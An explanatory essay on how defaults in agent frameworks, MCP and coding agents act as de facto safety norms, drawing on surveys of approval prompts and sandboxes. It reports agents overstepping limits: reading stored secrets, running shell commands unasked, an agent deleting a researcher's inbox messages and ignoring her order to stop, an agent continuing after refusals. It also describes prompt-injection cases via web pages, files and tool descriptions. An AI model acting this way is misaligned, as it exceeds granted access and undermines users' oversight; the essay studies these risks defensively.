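# How Commercial Developer Tools Set Safety Norms for AI Agents

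## Agents, the tools used to build them, and the settings they inherit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. If a customer complains about a faulty lamp, for example, a chatbot can offer advice, while an agent with the right tools can also find the order, check the shop's returns policy and issue a refund.

Most companies that deploy agents download or rent most of the software around the model, including a kit that runs the agent, ready-made connections to email and payment services, and a place to keep passwords. These products come with settings, some of which determine how much the agent can do before a person reviews its actions. A default is the setting that applies when the builder or user doesn't choose one. A missing safeguard also counts as a default, such as when a kit deletes files without a confirmation step.

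### The parts of an agent

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, the environment where the tools run, and the privileges available there.

The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. An agent framework is the software that runs this loop and supplies its settings, including whether the loop pauses for a person before a given tool runs.

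Many tools need a credential, such as a password or a token (a string that grants access to whoever presents it). The agent and its tools run on a machine, such as a laptop or a rented cloud server, with its own files, network connections and stored secrets. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for the access an agent gets from that machine without anyone deliberately granting it.

Goel tested how readily an agent uses such access by building a small one on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and running it through four scenarios, ten times each, without protections. When secrets were stored in environment variables (named values that programs on the machine can read), the agent accessed them in all ten runs. In another scenario, it ran shell commands in four of ten runs, although its tools for reading and writing files would have sufficed. Ten runs of scenarios built to expose risks cannot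 show how often those risks occur in real deployments, but they do show that these risks can arise without a software bug.

### Who makes the tools

A software development kit (SDK) is a package of ready-made code that developers use to build on a product or protocol. Agent frameworks usually ship as SDKs, so the two terms overlap. Their publishers include AI laboratories (OpenAI's Agents SDK), cloud companies (Strands Agents from Amazon Web Services, the AI SDK from Vercel) and start-ups such as Portia AI. Much of this code is open source, even when a company pays for its development.

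Some laboratories go further and rent out a complete system for running agents. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a blog post by hi120ki, lists what developers otherwise have to do themselves: build the loop, set up a sandbox, prepare the systems that execute tools, and manage credentials. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, does all of this work. Its customers inherit many more decisions from Anthropic than firms that write their own loop do.

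Developers can keep an agent's credentials in a vault, a product that stores them apart from the agent and supplies or applies them when needed. With the vaults described in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the agent can use a key without seeing its value. OpenAI's vault gives the agent a placeholder, and a network proxy swaps in the real secret when a request leaves for an approved address. Vaults are older than agents, and infrastructure companies sell general-purpose ones. HashiCorp's *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server* is a tutorial for linking one to a coding assistant. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, the agent in most production deployments still holds its own tokens, so an agent that goes wrong has access to them.

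### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives developers a common format for connecting AI products to outside services. Before it, they wrote a separate connector for each pairing of product and service. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it.

MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application that the user sees. A server is a program that offers tools or data. A client is a component of the host that maintains its connection to one server. The Model Context Protocol overview uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. When the editor connects to a server from Sentry, a company that tracks software errors, it creates one client, and when it also connects to a server for local files, it creates a second. The host combines the tool lists from all connected servers and gives the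 combined list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the host intercepts the request, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the conversation.

The Model Context Protocol's architecture description assigns most of the safety work to the host, which enforces security policies and consent requirements, while servers should be "extremely easy to build". The protocol does not dictate how a host should obtain consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, but it lets applications present tools however they like. In specifications of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application that never asks its user to approve a tool call can still conform.

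Servers can be local or remote, and the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), defines a standard transport for each. A local server uses "stdio", short for standard input and output. The client launches the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the input and output channels that the operating system gives every program. A remote server uses "Streamable HTTP" to receive requests at a web address, and it typically serves many clients.

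Stdio and remote servers carry different risks. Outsiders can't call a stdio server over the internet, but it runs on the user's own computer and is often written by a stranger. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places it inside the same trust boundary as the host. A remote server keeps its code off the user's machine but, like any web service, needs authentication, which checks who is calling, and authorization, which decides what that caller may do.

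### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. This works because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model may treat either as an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a web page containing instructions to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a link. Opening the link discloses the address, even if the agent's tool for accessing the records can only read them. In Goel's unprotected runs, instructions planted in files succeeded nine times out of ten. The user is honest and may notice nothing, so the damage depends on what the agent had permission to do.

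### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a shop with eight employees sells lamps online and spends too many hours on refund requests. One employee, a decent programmer with no background in security, builds an agent in two days. It reads new mail in the support inbox, finds the order, compares the request with a returns policy in a text file, issues a refund through the payment company Stripe and writes a reply. The refund tool is a short function the programmer wrote to call Stripe. The mailbox tool is a local MCP server that somebody else wrote. Everything runs on an office computer that also holds the shop's accounts, and the programmer changes a default setting only if it prevents the agent from working.

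The design is realistic. In Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, Portia AI demonstrates an agent that reads a refund request from a Gmail inbox, checks it against a policy file and creates the refund with Stripe's tools. Portia's agent pauses for a person before the money moves, because its builders added a hook, a piece of code that runs ahead of a chosen tool. The lamp shop's programmer added nothing of the kind. By leaving the settings alone, the shop has accepted an answer to each of these questions:

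1. Which actions need approval? Suppose the framework is the AI SDK. By default, according to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, a tool with code attached runs automatically when the model calls it, and the builder has to name the tools that should wait. The shop's refunds therefore go out unseen. OpenAI's Agents SDK also leaves the builder to mark sensitive tools one by one, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that applications built with it do not automatically inherit the review system of Codex, the company's coding agent. In Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, too, the approval step is something the builder attaches.

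The answer changes if the refund tool comes from a remote server. A developer who connects one through OpenAI's API gets an approval request for every call by default. OpenAI turns this off in its own sample code, and explains that the sample only queries public documentation. Stripe also runs a remote server, and Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists refunds among the actions that a person must confirm in Stripe's Dashboard when an agent acts under that person's login. This check is separate from any approval setting in the agent's software, so the same refund might need no approvals or two, depending on how the programmer connected the tool.

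2. What can the process reach? The agent is an ordinary program with the rights of the account that started it. On this computer those rights extend to the accounts folder and the office network, neither of which a refund requires. The mailbox server has similar reach, since the stdio transport starts a program without confining it. Had the shop rented a hosted service with a sandbox, the service's settings would have drawn the boundary.

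3. Where is the payment key? It sits in a configuration file beside the agent's code, where other programs running under the same account can read it. The programmer could have learned this habit from vendors. The setup instructions for Portia's demonstration have the user copy a sample file and paste the keys into it. For an earlier, local version of its MCP server, Stripe published a sample configuration that switched on every tool, refunds included, and took the account's secret key as a setting. Stripe now recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, or else special agent keys with only the permissions the agent needs. It also announced that from December 2026 its MCP server would refuse full-access keys. That change does not reach the lamp shop, whose homemade function calls Stripe directly.

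4. Who may call the refund tool? While the tool is a function inside the agent's program, outsiders have no address at which to call it. Suppose the shop later moves it to a remote MCP server, so that staff can issue refunds from their own chat assistants. The specification requires servers to implement access controls, but somebody still has to build them or switch them on. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers on the public internet, and 3,233 of them (40.55%) had no authentication at all. When the researchers examined a random selection of the open servers, most turned out to be tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them. One belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, and it gave any caller more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

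5. What does the system log? With OpenAI's Agents SDK the answer would be nearly everything. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes tracing as on by default in normal server-side use, with a record of each model call, each tool call and each tool's output, which the builder can inspect in an OpenAI dashboard. For a refund agent that record would include customers' emails and order details. It would help the shop reconstruct a mistaken refund, and it would also put a copy of its customers' data with another company. OpenAI cautions separately that some of the SDK's logs may contain user data unless the builder turns that off.

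6. Which third-party code does the shop trust? It trusts the mailbox server, because the programmer installed it. OpenAI's sample code for local servers shows how little ceremony this involves: one command downloads a package from a public registry and starts it, with no version specified, so a later download may bring different code. The server's author also writes the tool descriptions that the model reads, which gives that author a way to put text in front of the agent. MCP's rules on tools oblige clients to distrust a server's annotations, its notes on how a tool behaves, unless the server is a trusted one, and they leave open which servers those are. OpenAI advises developers to prefer servers run by the service's own provider, and warns that even a server in good standing may change what its tools do without notice.

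## When a shipped default becomes a safety norm

The lamp shop's agent issues refunds without human review because its framework runs tools that way by default. In one shop, that is a detail of one program. If most small retailers used the same framework, kept the default and considered that normal, the framework's publisher would have set how carefully the whole trade guards its refunds, without any law or formal standard.

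### What a de facto norm is

A de facto norm is a practice that most builders follow, and treat as acceptable, without any law requiring it. Applied to a software setting, the definition has four conditions:

1. Most builders in a stated group run their agents with the setting.
2. They treat it as acceptable, so a builder who keeps it doesn't have to explain why.
3. No law requires it.
4. They could choose differently at a reasonable cost.

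A practice that a group treats as normal is a safety norm when it affects what an agent can do before a person or another program checks it. The definition has to name the group because a practice that is normal among hobbyists may be unacceptable at a bank.

Acceptance is the hardest of these conditions to observe. One sign of it would be a client who asks why the agent pays refunds without approval and drops the question when the builder answers that the framework works that way.

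Suppose, conversely, that every small retailer's agent did wait for a person before paying. This would be a de facto norm if the shops could drop the approval, no law stopped them, and they kept it because their tools came that way and dropping it would look careless. If a law required the approval, a shop that skipped it would risk a penalty. If a formal standard required it, meaning a written specification against which somebody can check a product, a shop that skipped it could no longer claim to conform and might lose customers, but would break no law. If the approval were only recommended, a shop could ignore the advice and face only the risk it warns about. The approval could also be a technical constraint. For example, if the payment company's servers rejected every refund that no person had confirmed, the programmer couldn't remove the approval step.

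These categories can overlap. Builders may follow a formal standard mainly because their SDK implements it, and many may never have read the standard.

### Four cases that test the definition

A shipped default doesn't become a norm if most users override it. OpenAI's API, for example, requires approval for remote MCP calls by default, but OpenAI's sample code turns that approval off. If most builders paste the sample, their agents run without approval, and the norm comes from the sample instead of the default. A test for a norm therefore has to examine the settings that agents actually run with, since the documentation only gives the default.

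A sound recommendation may change few people's behavior, even if nobody disputes it. Twitter publicly advised its users to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. The norm among its users was still a password alone, and Twitter reported that 2.3% of active accounts had two-factor authentication turned on in the second half of 2020.

A limit that users can't switch off, such as Stripe's ban on full-access keys at its MCP server, fails the fourth condition. Builders who connect through that server must use a narrower key, so we can't infer from their use of one what they consider acceptable. The ban also covers only that server, and Stripe can change it. Builders who call Stripe directly, as the lamp shop does, can still choose their key, so a norm can form among them.

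The last case is a safeguard missing from a first release. MCP's original specification, from November 2024, had no authorization rules for remote servers, and the protocol's maintainers added them in March 2025. The gap couldn't be a norm on launch day, because nobody had built anything yet. It could become one if builders put up servers without access checks and their colleagues and clients didn't object. We can find out by watching what builders do once the safeguard exists. In Zhou and colleagues' count, a large minority of live remote servers had no authentication, so running without it was not a de facto norm among remote servers as a whole. It might still be one in a smaller group, such as people putting up demonstrations.

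### The argument in four premises

The case for treating shipped settings as safety norms runs as follows:

1. A few tools reach a large share of deployed agents.
2. Most builders keep the settings those tools give them.
3. The settings contain assumptions about security.
4. No binding public rule fixes the same settings first.

So the settings act as safety norms.

If a few tools are widely used and builders keep their default settings, a large share of agents will run with the same settings. This shared practice affects safety because the defaults contain security assumptions. No public rule required the practice, and builders could have changed the defaults.

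However, the premises don't show that builders accept the settings as norms. A programmer who has never opened the settings page follows a pattern without holding any view about it. One reply is to claim only that the settings "act as" norms, because they have the same effect on behavior whatever builders think. The other is to argue that people read a default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* that people took a policymaker's choice of default as a sign of what the policymaker thought they should do. A programmer new to agents may read the defaults in a famous lab's kit the same way. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for most purposes, because an attacker benefits equally from a setting that builders endorse and one they have never noticed.

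Settings contain security assumptions. Running a tool as soon as the model requests it is safe only if nobody hostile wrote any of the text the model has read, and starting a local server with all of the user's rights is safe only if the server's author is trustworthy. Platforms for building agents often rely on the customer to add protection. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents from public information and found that consumer products tended to have built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents generally offered them as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index described ways to set up guardrails but no sandbox or other containment. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies assemble agents from templates, requires approval for actions by default, but agents triggered by an event can run in the background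 without it.

General law already binds the lamp shop. The European Union's data protection regulation, for instance, requires security "appropriate" to the risk, but it doesn't specify whether a refund tool should wait for a person's approval or which folders the agent's process may read. Somebody has to turn "appropriate" into concrete settings, and if the shop doesn't, the defaults chosen by its framework's publisher apply.

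### How many agents share the same tools

Developers have taken up agents quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used agents at work, compared with 31% in the company's 2025 Developer Survey. Most of the growth came from daily users, whose share rose from 14% to 37%.

I would not read the near-doubling too literally.

The April survey had only about 1,100 respondents. The share of people using no AI also rose, from 14% to 21%, so the two samples probably differed. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Its respondents are not a random sample, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

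JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a larger survey, found still higher use. Between May and July 2026, 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed used coding agents at work at least weekly. The survey used regional quotas and weighting to match the world's developer population. JetBrains sells coding agents itself, but it found that more developers used competitors' tools at work. Anthropic's Claude Code had 39%, GitHub Copilot 21%, OpenAI's Codex 16% and Cursor 12%, against about 9% for JetBrains' own AI products. These shares overlap because many developers use more than one tool.

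Other counts put the leaders higher. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives 66% for Claude Code and 59% for Copilot, apparently among people who use coding agents rather than all developers. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts code changes instead of people. Claude Code accounted for 77% of the 136.1 million changes on public GitHub that the firm could attribute to a coding agent, and the top three agents together accounted for 91%. But Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests, each of which can bundle many changes, and Replit's agent in the checkpoints it saves after each prompt. The data also leave out private company code. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but in all of these sources, a handful of products dominate.

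The leading tools can change within months. In JetBrains' surveys, Claude Code rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the summer, and Codex rose from 3% to 16%, while Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. If rival products ship different settings, a norm that depends on one product may not last long.

Developers use coding agents, but they build agents like the lamp shop's refund agent, and the market for the frameworks they build with is much more divided. In the text of *Agents on a leash*, LangChain leads with 22%, followed by OpenClaw (17%), Terminal Use (15%), and LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK (14% each). The article's chart has different figures, with OpenAI's SDK at 27%, LangChain at 26%, Vercel's AI SDK at 11% and Strands Agents at 4%. No framework has a majority in either set of figures, so none can alone set a norm for all builders, but several can together if they make the same choice.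 OpenAI's Agents SDK, the AI SDK and Strands Agents all leave the builder to decide which tools need approval, so a programmer who moves from one to another will have the same starting point.

Connectors are more concentrated than frameworks. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of their 30 agents, against 6 for Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Their data stop at the end of 2025. They also chose agents for prominence and excluded development frameworks, so the share of all deployed agents that support MCP may differ. Almost all of the 30 rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Agents that share a model can share its weaknesses, including susceptibility to prompt injection, but the model doesn't determine whether a refund needs approval or which files a process can open.

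In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the MCP SDKs at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads can far outnumber users or programs, because software teams use automated systems that rebuild and test a program after each change, often downloading every package again. If a team building one agent does this 40 times a day, that agent generates 1,200 downloads in a 30-day month, and about 333,000 such agents would account for the entire 400 million. A build can also download an SDK because another package depends on it, even if the developer never uses MCP.

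Download counts can also understate use. A large company may download the SDK once, store a copy and install it on thousands of machines, and a single installation may serve a million customers. The fourfold rise is good evidence of growing activity around MCP, although some of it may come from coding agents that install packages and run tests far more often than people did. Nor can we tell from a download which settings the builder kept.

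The evidence for the first premise is therefore strong for coding agents and MCP but weak for frameworks, where the claim depends on defaults that competing products share.

### Why builders keep what they are given

Most of the evidence that people keep defaults comes from outside AI. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% opted in. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate. The answers were hypothetical, but changing them took almost no effort, so laziness alone can't explain the gap.

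The pattern is similar when real money is at stake. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86%. Many of those enrolled also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research, though the effect varied widely between studies.

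Research on how programmers write code gives little reason to think they examine everything they inherit, even though they have technical knowledge and changing settings is part of their job. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code that matched examples posted on Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure example. An insecure snippet doesn't always give an attacker a way in, but these got through whatever review the apps had before release.

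In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) gave 54 Android developers programming tasks and controlled which sources they could consult. Developers restricted to Stack Overflow wrote code that was significantly less secure than that of developers restricted to the official documentation, but more of it worked. A developer with a deadline notices at once when code doesn't work, but may never notice that working code is insecure.

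The same asymmetry should apply to agent settings, which makes the second premise less general than it looks. Builders have no reason to change a permissive default, because it usually causes no trouble, but they look for a way to turn off a restrictive one when it interrupts people or breaks a feature. The lamp shop's programmer, who changes a setting only if it prevents the agent from working, would keep every permissive default and remove some of the protective ones. Pension enrollment causes no similar daily friction. The general research therefore better supports the claim that builders keep defaults that lack safeguards than the claim that they keep inconvenient safeguards.

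Direct evidence about agents is thinner and harder to interpret. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system. Some may have chosen this deliberately, while others may have kept a coding agent's default. Keeping an approval prompt also doesn't mean reading it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% of developers who reviewed code carefully often approved some actions without a close look.

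Coding agents may also be taking over the copying. If the lamp shop's programmer asks one to build the refund agent, it may pick the framework and write the configuration. Lulla and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* that a coding tool with consistent preferences embeds them across many codebases, which no single developer's decision could do. They cite a study by Ong and Vikati, who sent 2,430 open-ended prompts to three versions of Claude Code and found systematic preferences for particular libraries. These preferences sometimes changed with a new model. In one category, the database library Drizzle entirely replaced its rival Prisma. The paper by Lulla and colleagues is a plan for an experiment and has no results yet. It concerns the choice of libraries, so applying its argument to security settings is an inference,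 though a plausible one, because choosing a framework also means choosing its defaults.

### Lessig's argument that code regulates

The idea that software can constrain people as rules do is older than AI agents. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig set it out in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which distinguishes four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, which is the built environment offline and code online. For example, a law can forbid speeding, neighbors can disapprove of it, fuel prices can make it expensive, and a speed bump can make it uncomfortable.

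Lessig compares two university networks in the 1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a socket and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, users had to register their machines first, and the network could trace activity back to them. People had more privacy at Chicago than at Harvard under much the same laws, because the network administrators had made different decisions. Lessig worried that such decisions have the effect of regulation without the public argument that normally comes first.

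Defaults fit Lessig's account only partly. A network that refuses unregistered machines constrains everyone who uses it, but builders using a framework that runs tools without approval can add an approval step. Such a default has influence only if builders keep it, so Lessig's argument can't replace the evidence about their behavior. Lessig also treated norms and architecture as separate forces, with a community enforcing the norms. On that view, a default starts as architecture and becomes a norm only when builders begin to expect it of one another.

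### Large firms, auditors and insurers

One objection is that serious companies set their own safety rules instead of adopting a tool's defaults. A bank's security department decides which tools employees may install and what those tools may access. Vendors sell controls for this purpose. Anthropic, for example, lets an administrator authorize an MCP connector once for a whole organization, and employees then get access through their existing company accounts.

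This objection limits the argument considerably, because the bank has made a decision and its vendor's original setting no longer determines what its agents can do. Defaults still survive inside a large firm that uses the same feature, though. Each employee inherits a setting from the administrator instead of the vendor, and the administrator works with the controls the vendor offers.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), about 45% of the people who gave their employer's size worked alone or in organizations with fewer than 100 employees, and about 30% worked in organizations with 1,000 or more. Small organizations can have excellent security, but few have a security department. The argument therefore still covers a large group of builders, but it may cover a much smaller share of the customers or money at risk, because one agent at a bank can affect more people than a thousand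 agents at small shops.

Another objection is that customers, auditors and insurers also set norms. Insurers have already overridden a default. As ransomware losses grew around 2020, many of them required multi-factor authentication for cyber insurance, and companies that had ignored years of advice turned it on.

Auditors already influence agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents they studied had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 (under which an independent auditor reports on a company's controls) or ISO 27001 (a standard for managing information security). Only 15 referred to an AI safety framework. Business customers often demand compliance reports before signing a contract, which probably explains much of the difference.

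Such audits, though, cover whether a company controls access to its systems and follows its own procedures, not which of an agent's tools should require a person's approval. HubSpot's Breeze has compliance certifications and has undergone an outside security test, but Staufer and colleagues note that customers are still responsible for agent-specific guardrails. Without a detailed rule, an auditor will probably judge an agent by what similar companies do. If those companies all run the framework's standard configuration, the auditor may well accept it, which would give the default a form of acceptance that download counts and adoption surveys can't show.

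## Approval prompts and sandboxes

Software can limit an agent by asking a person to approve an action before it happens, or by running the agent in a sandbox. The lamp shop's refund agent has neither limit, because its framework leaves both to the programmer. Most coding agents ship with at least one. Developers use coding agents every day, so most of the evidence on how people treat such settings, and how much protection the settings give, comes from these products.

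### How a tool decides whether an action runs

Because the model only writes requests, the software around it can stop an action before it happens. Suppose the lamp shop's programmer asks a coding agent to repair the returns page on the shop's website, and the model requests a command that deletes a folder of old images. Products differ in the details, but the software typically goes through these steps:

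1. It holds the command and compares it with a list of rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes three kinds of rule in Claude Code: allow, ask and deny. A rule can cover a command, a file path, a web domain or an MCP server.
2. If a deny rule covers the command, the software blocks it. An allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule produces an approval prompt. Several rules may match at once. In a prototype that Yan built, the most restrictive one takes priority.
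3. If no rule matches, the product's current mode determines what happens. In a manual mode, the programmer sees a prompt. In an automatic mode, a second model reviews the command. In a mode without review, the command runs.
4. Once the command starts, the sandbox's limits apply, if there is a sandbox. Deleting a folder inside the website project would succeed, while deleting the shop's accounts would fail. Some products then ask the person whether this one action may go beyond the sandbox.
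5. The software sends the result or the refusal back to the model, which writes its next request.

A refusal at step 2 or 3 stops one command, but the agent still has its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind those refusals.

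Answering a prompt with "always allow" adds a rule at step 1, so similar actions no longer produce a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that these answers steadily widen an agent's access and that products have no systematic way to narrow it again. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes an extreme case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. After giving a session access to a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session kept it and stayed in the app's history.

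Written instructions are weaker than rules enforced by separate software. Developers can give Claude Code or Cursor a file of plain-language instructions, such as a request never to touch the accounts folder, but these work only if the model follows them. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

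### Defaults and automatic modes in 2026

In early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tired of these prompts could set up the built-in sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, or turn off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic intended auto mode as a middle option, with a model deciding which actions to approve.

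By 7 August 2026, auto mode had become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users can still choose a different default. But if a developer installs Claude Code on one of these plans and never opens the settings, a model now reviews the agent's commands. In February, the developer would have reviewed them. If most users keep the new setting, this one product decision will have changed how developers normally supervise the most widely used coding agent.

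Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Manual review may not be a demanding standard, because Anthropic says it can become a habit. The company also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review), but they chose to use it, so some of the difference may reflect which teams adopted it.

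OpenAI's Codex had a more cautious default when Michael and Roesner tried it in late May and early June 2026. It asked the user for approval, and its automatic reviewer was off until the user turned it on. Once on, the reviewer covered every tool in the session, and the user couldn't exclude individual tools. In their April 2026 survey of products, Wang and colleagues describe Codex as running in a container, a kind of sandbox, without network access. Aider, another coding tool, had no sandbox.

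Michael and Roesner also tested general-purpose assistants and found that settings did not always do what their labels said. In the Claude chatbot, they left a tool on "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's record of the call marked it as not requiring approval. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked them to approve every action that had a permission attached. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, it offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. As with the lamp shop's refunds, whether the same action needed approval depended on how the user reached it. These products change often, so the findings describe a few weeks in 2026.

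### How people answer the prompts

An approval prompt protects the user only if someone considers the request. In Anthropic's logs, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier company figure of 93%. Two surveys from autumn 2026 give some idea of how closely developers review requests before approving them.

Wu and colleagues' finding that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some actions without close review comes from a survey of 203 people. They recruited respondents over five weeks in August and September 2026, partly through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and partly through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They offered respondents six dollars. Paid surveys attract careless and automated answers, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions. They first removed 122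 for faults such as duplication or failed attention checks, then 251 completed in less than 13 minutes, and then seven after reading suspicious cases individually. All 251 fast responses came through social media and referrals. The time limit may have excluded some honest respondents who worked quickly, but the main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

The 61% figure represents 64 of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The figure was 67% among the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. So we can infer little from careful code review about whether a developer also examines the actions an agent asks to take. A developer can return to a code change after the agent has finished, but an approval prompt arrives in the middle of other work and concerns effects that haven't happened yet,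 some of which will never appear in the code.

The figure also includes anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without looking closely. The shares for individual types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Some quick approvals are reasonable, since a developer may have seen the same harmless command many times. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about lists of actions that respondents had approved in advance. The results also depend on respondents' memories of the previous month, and respondents may not have noticed how closely they were looking.

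Among survey respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. Warning developers about the risks may therefore do little to make their approvals more careful, although a survey at one point in time can't establish cause and effect.

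Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 people, recruited without payment through industry contacts, Reddit and social networks. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so how much care people report depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

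About three-quarters of the respondents looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. But a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested whether the result ran.

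### Do approval prompts fail as safeguards?

A 97% approval rate alone can't show whether people still read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 deserve a refusal. A perfectly attentive person would approve 970, but so would someone who refuses 30 at random. To tell them apart, we would need to know which requests were bad.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or block every action. These participants blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. They were clearly reading the prompts, but they still approved an average of nearly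 three unrequested actions each.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. The unrequested action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. The group blocked about 68% of the other unrequested actions, but about a third of its members still approved reading bank transactions.

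For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight routine actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested actions that went beyond the task. Participants in this group blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so seeing far fewer prompts did not make people more selective in this experiment.

The remaining participants wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, and overall they blocked only about 40%. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had finished, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the result is evidence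 against the idea that vendors could solve the problem by having users set their own policies instead of inheriting one.

Participants had no real money or messages at stake, which may have made them careless. But the sessions took about 11 minutes and showed at most 18 prompts, as many as a developer may see during one task. The experiment therefore did not measure how well people judge prompts after months of seeing them, when habituation, the fading of attention to a repeated signal, would be strongest. I would treat its 60% as an estimate of how well people do while their attention is fairly fresh.

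The best reply to the worry about habituation is that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than judging each action. Anthropic's usage data from early 2026 fits this account. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Blockchain News reports that, in the same data, new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

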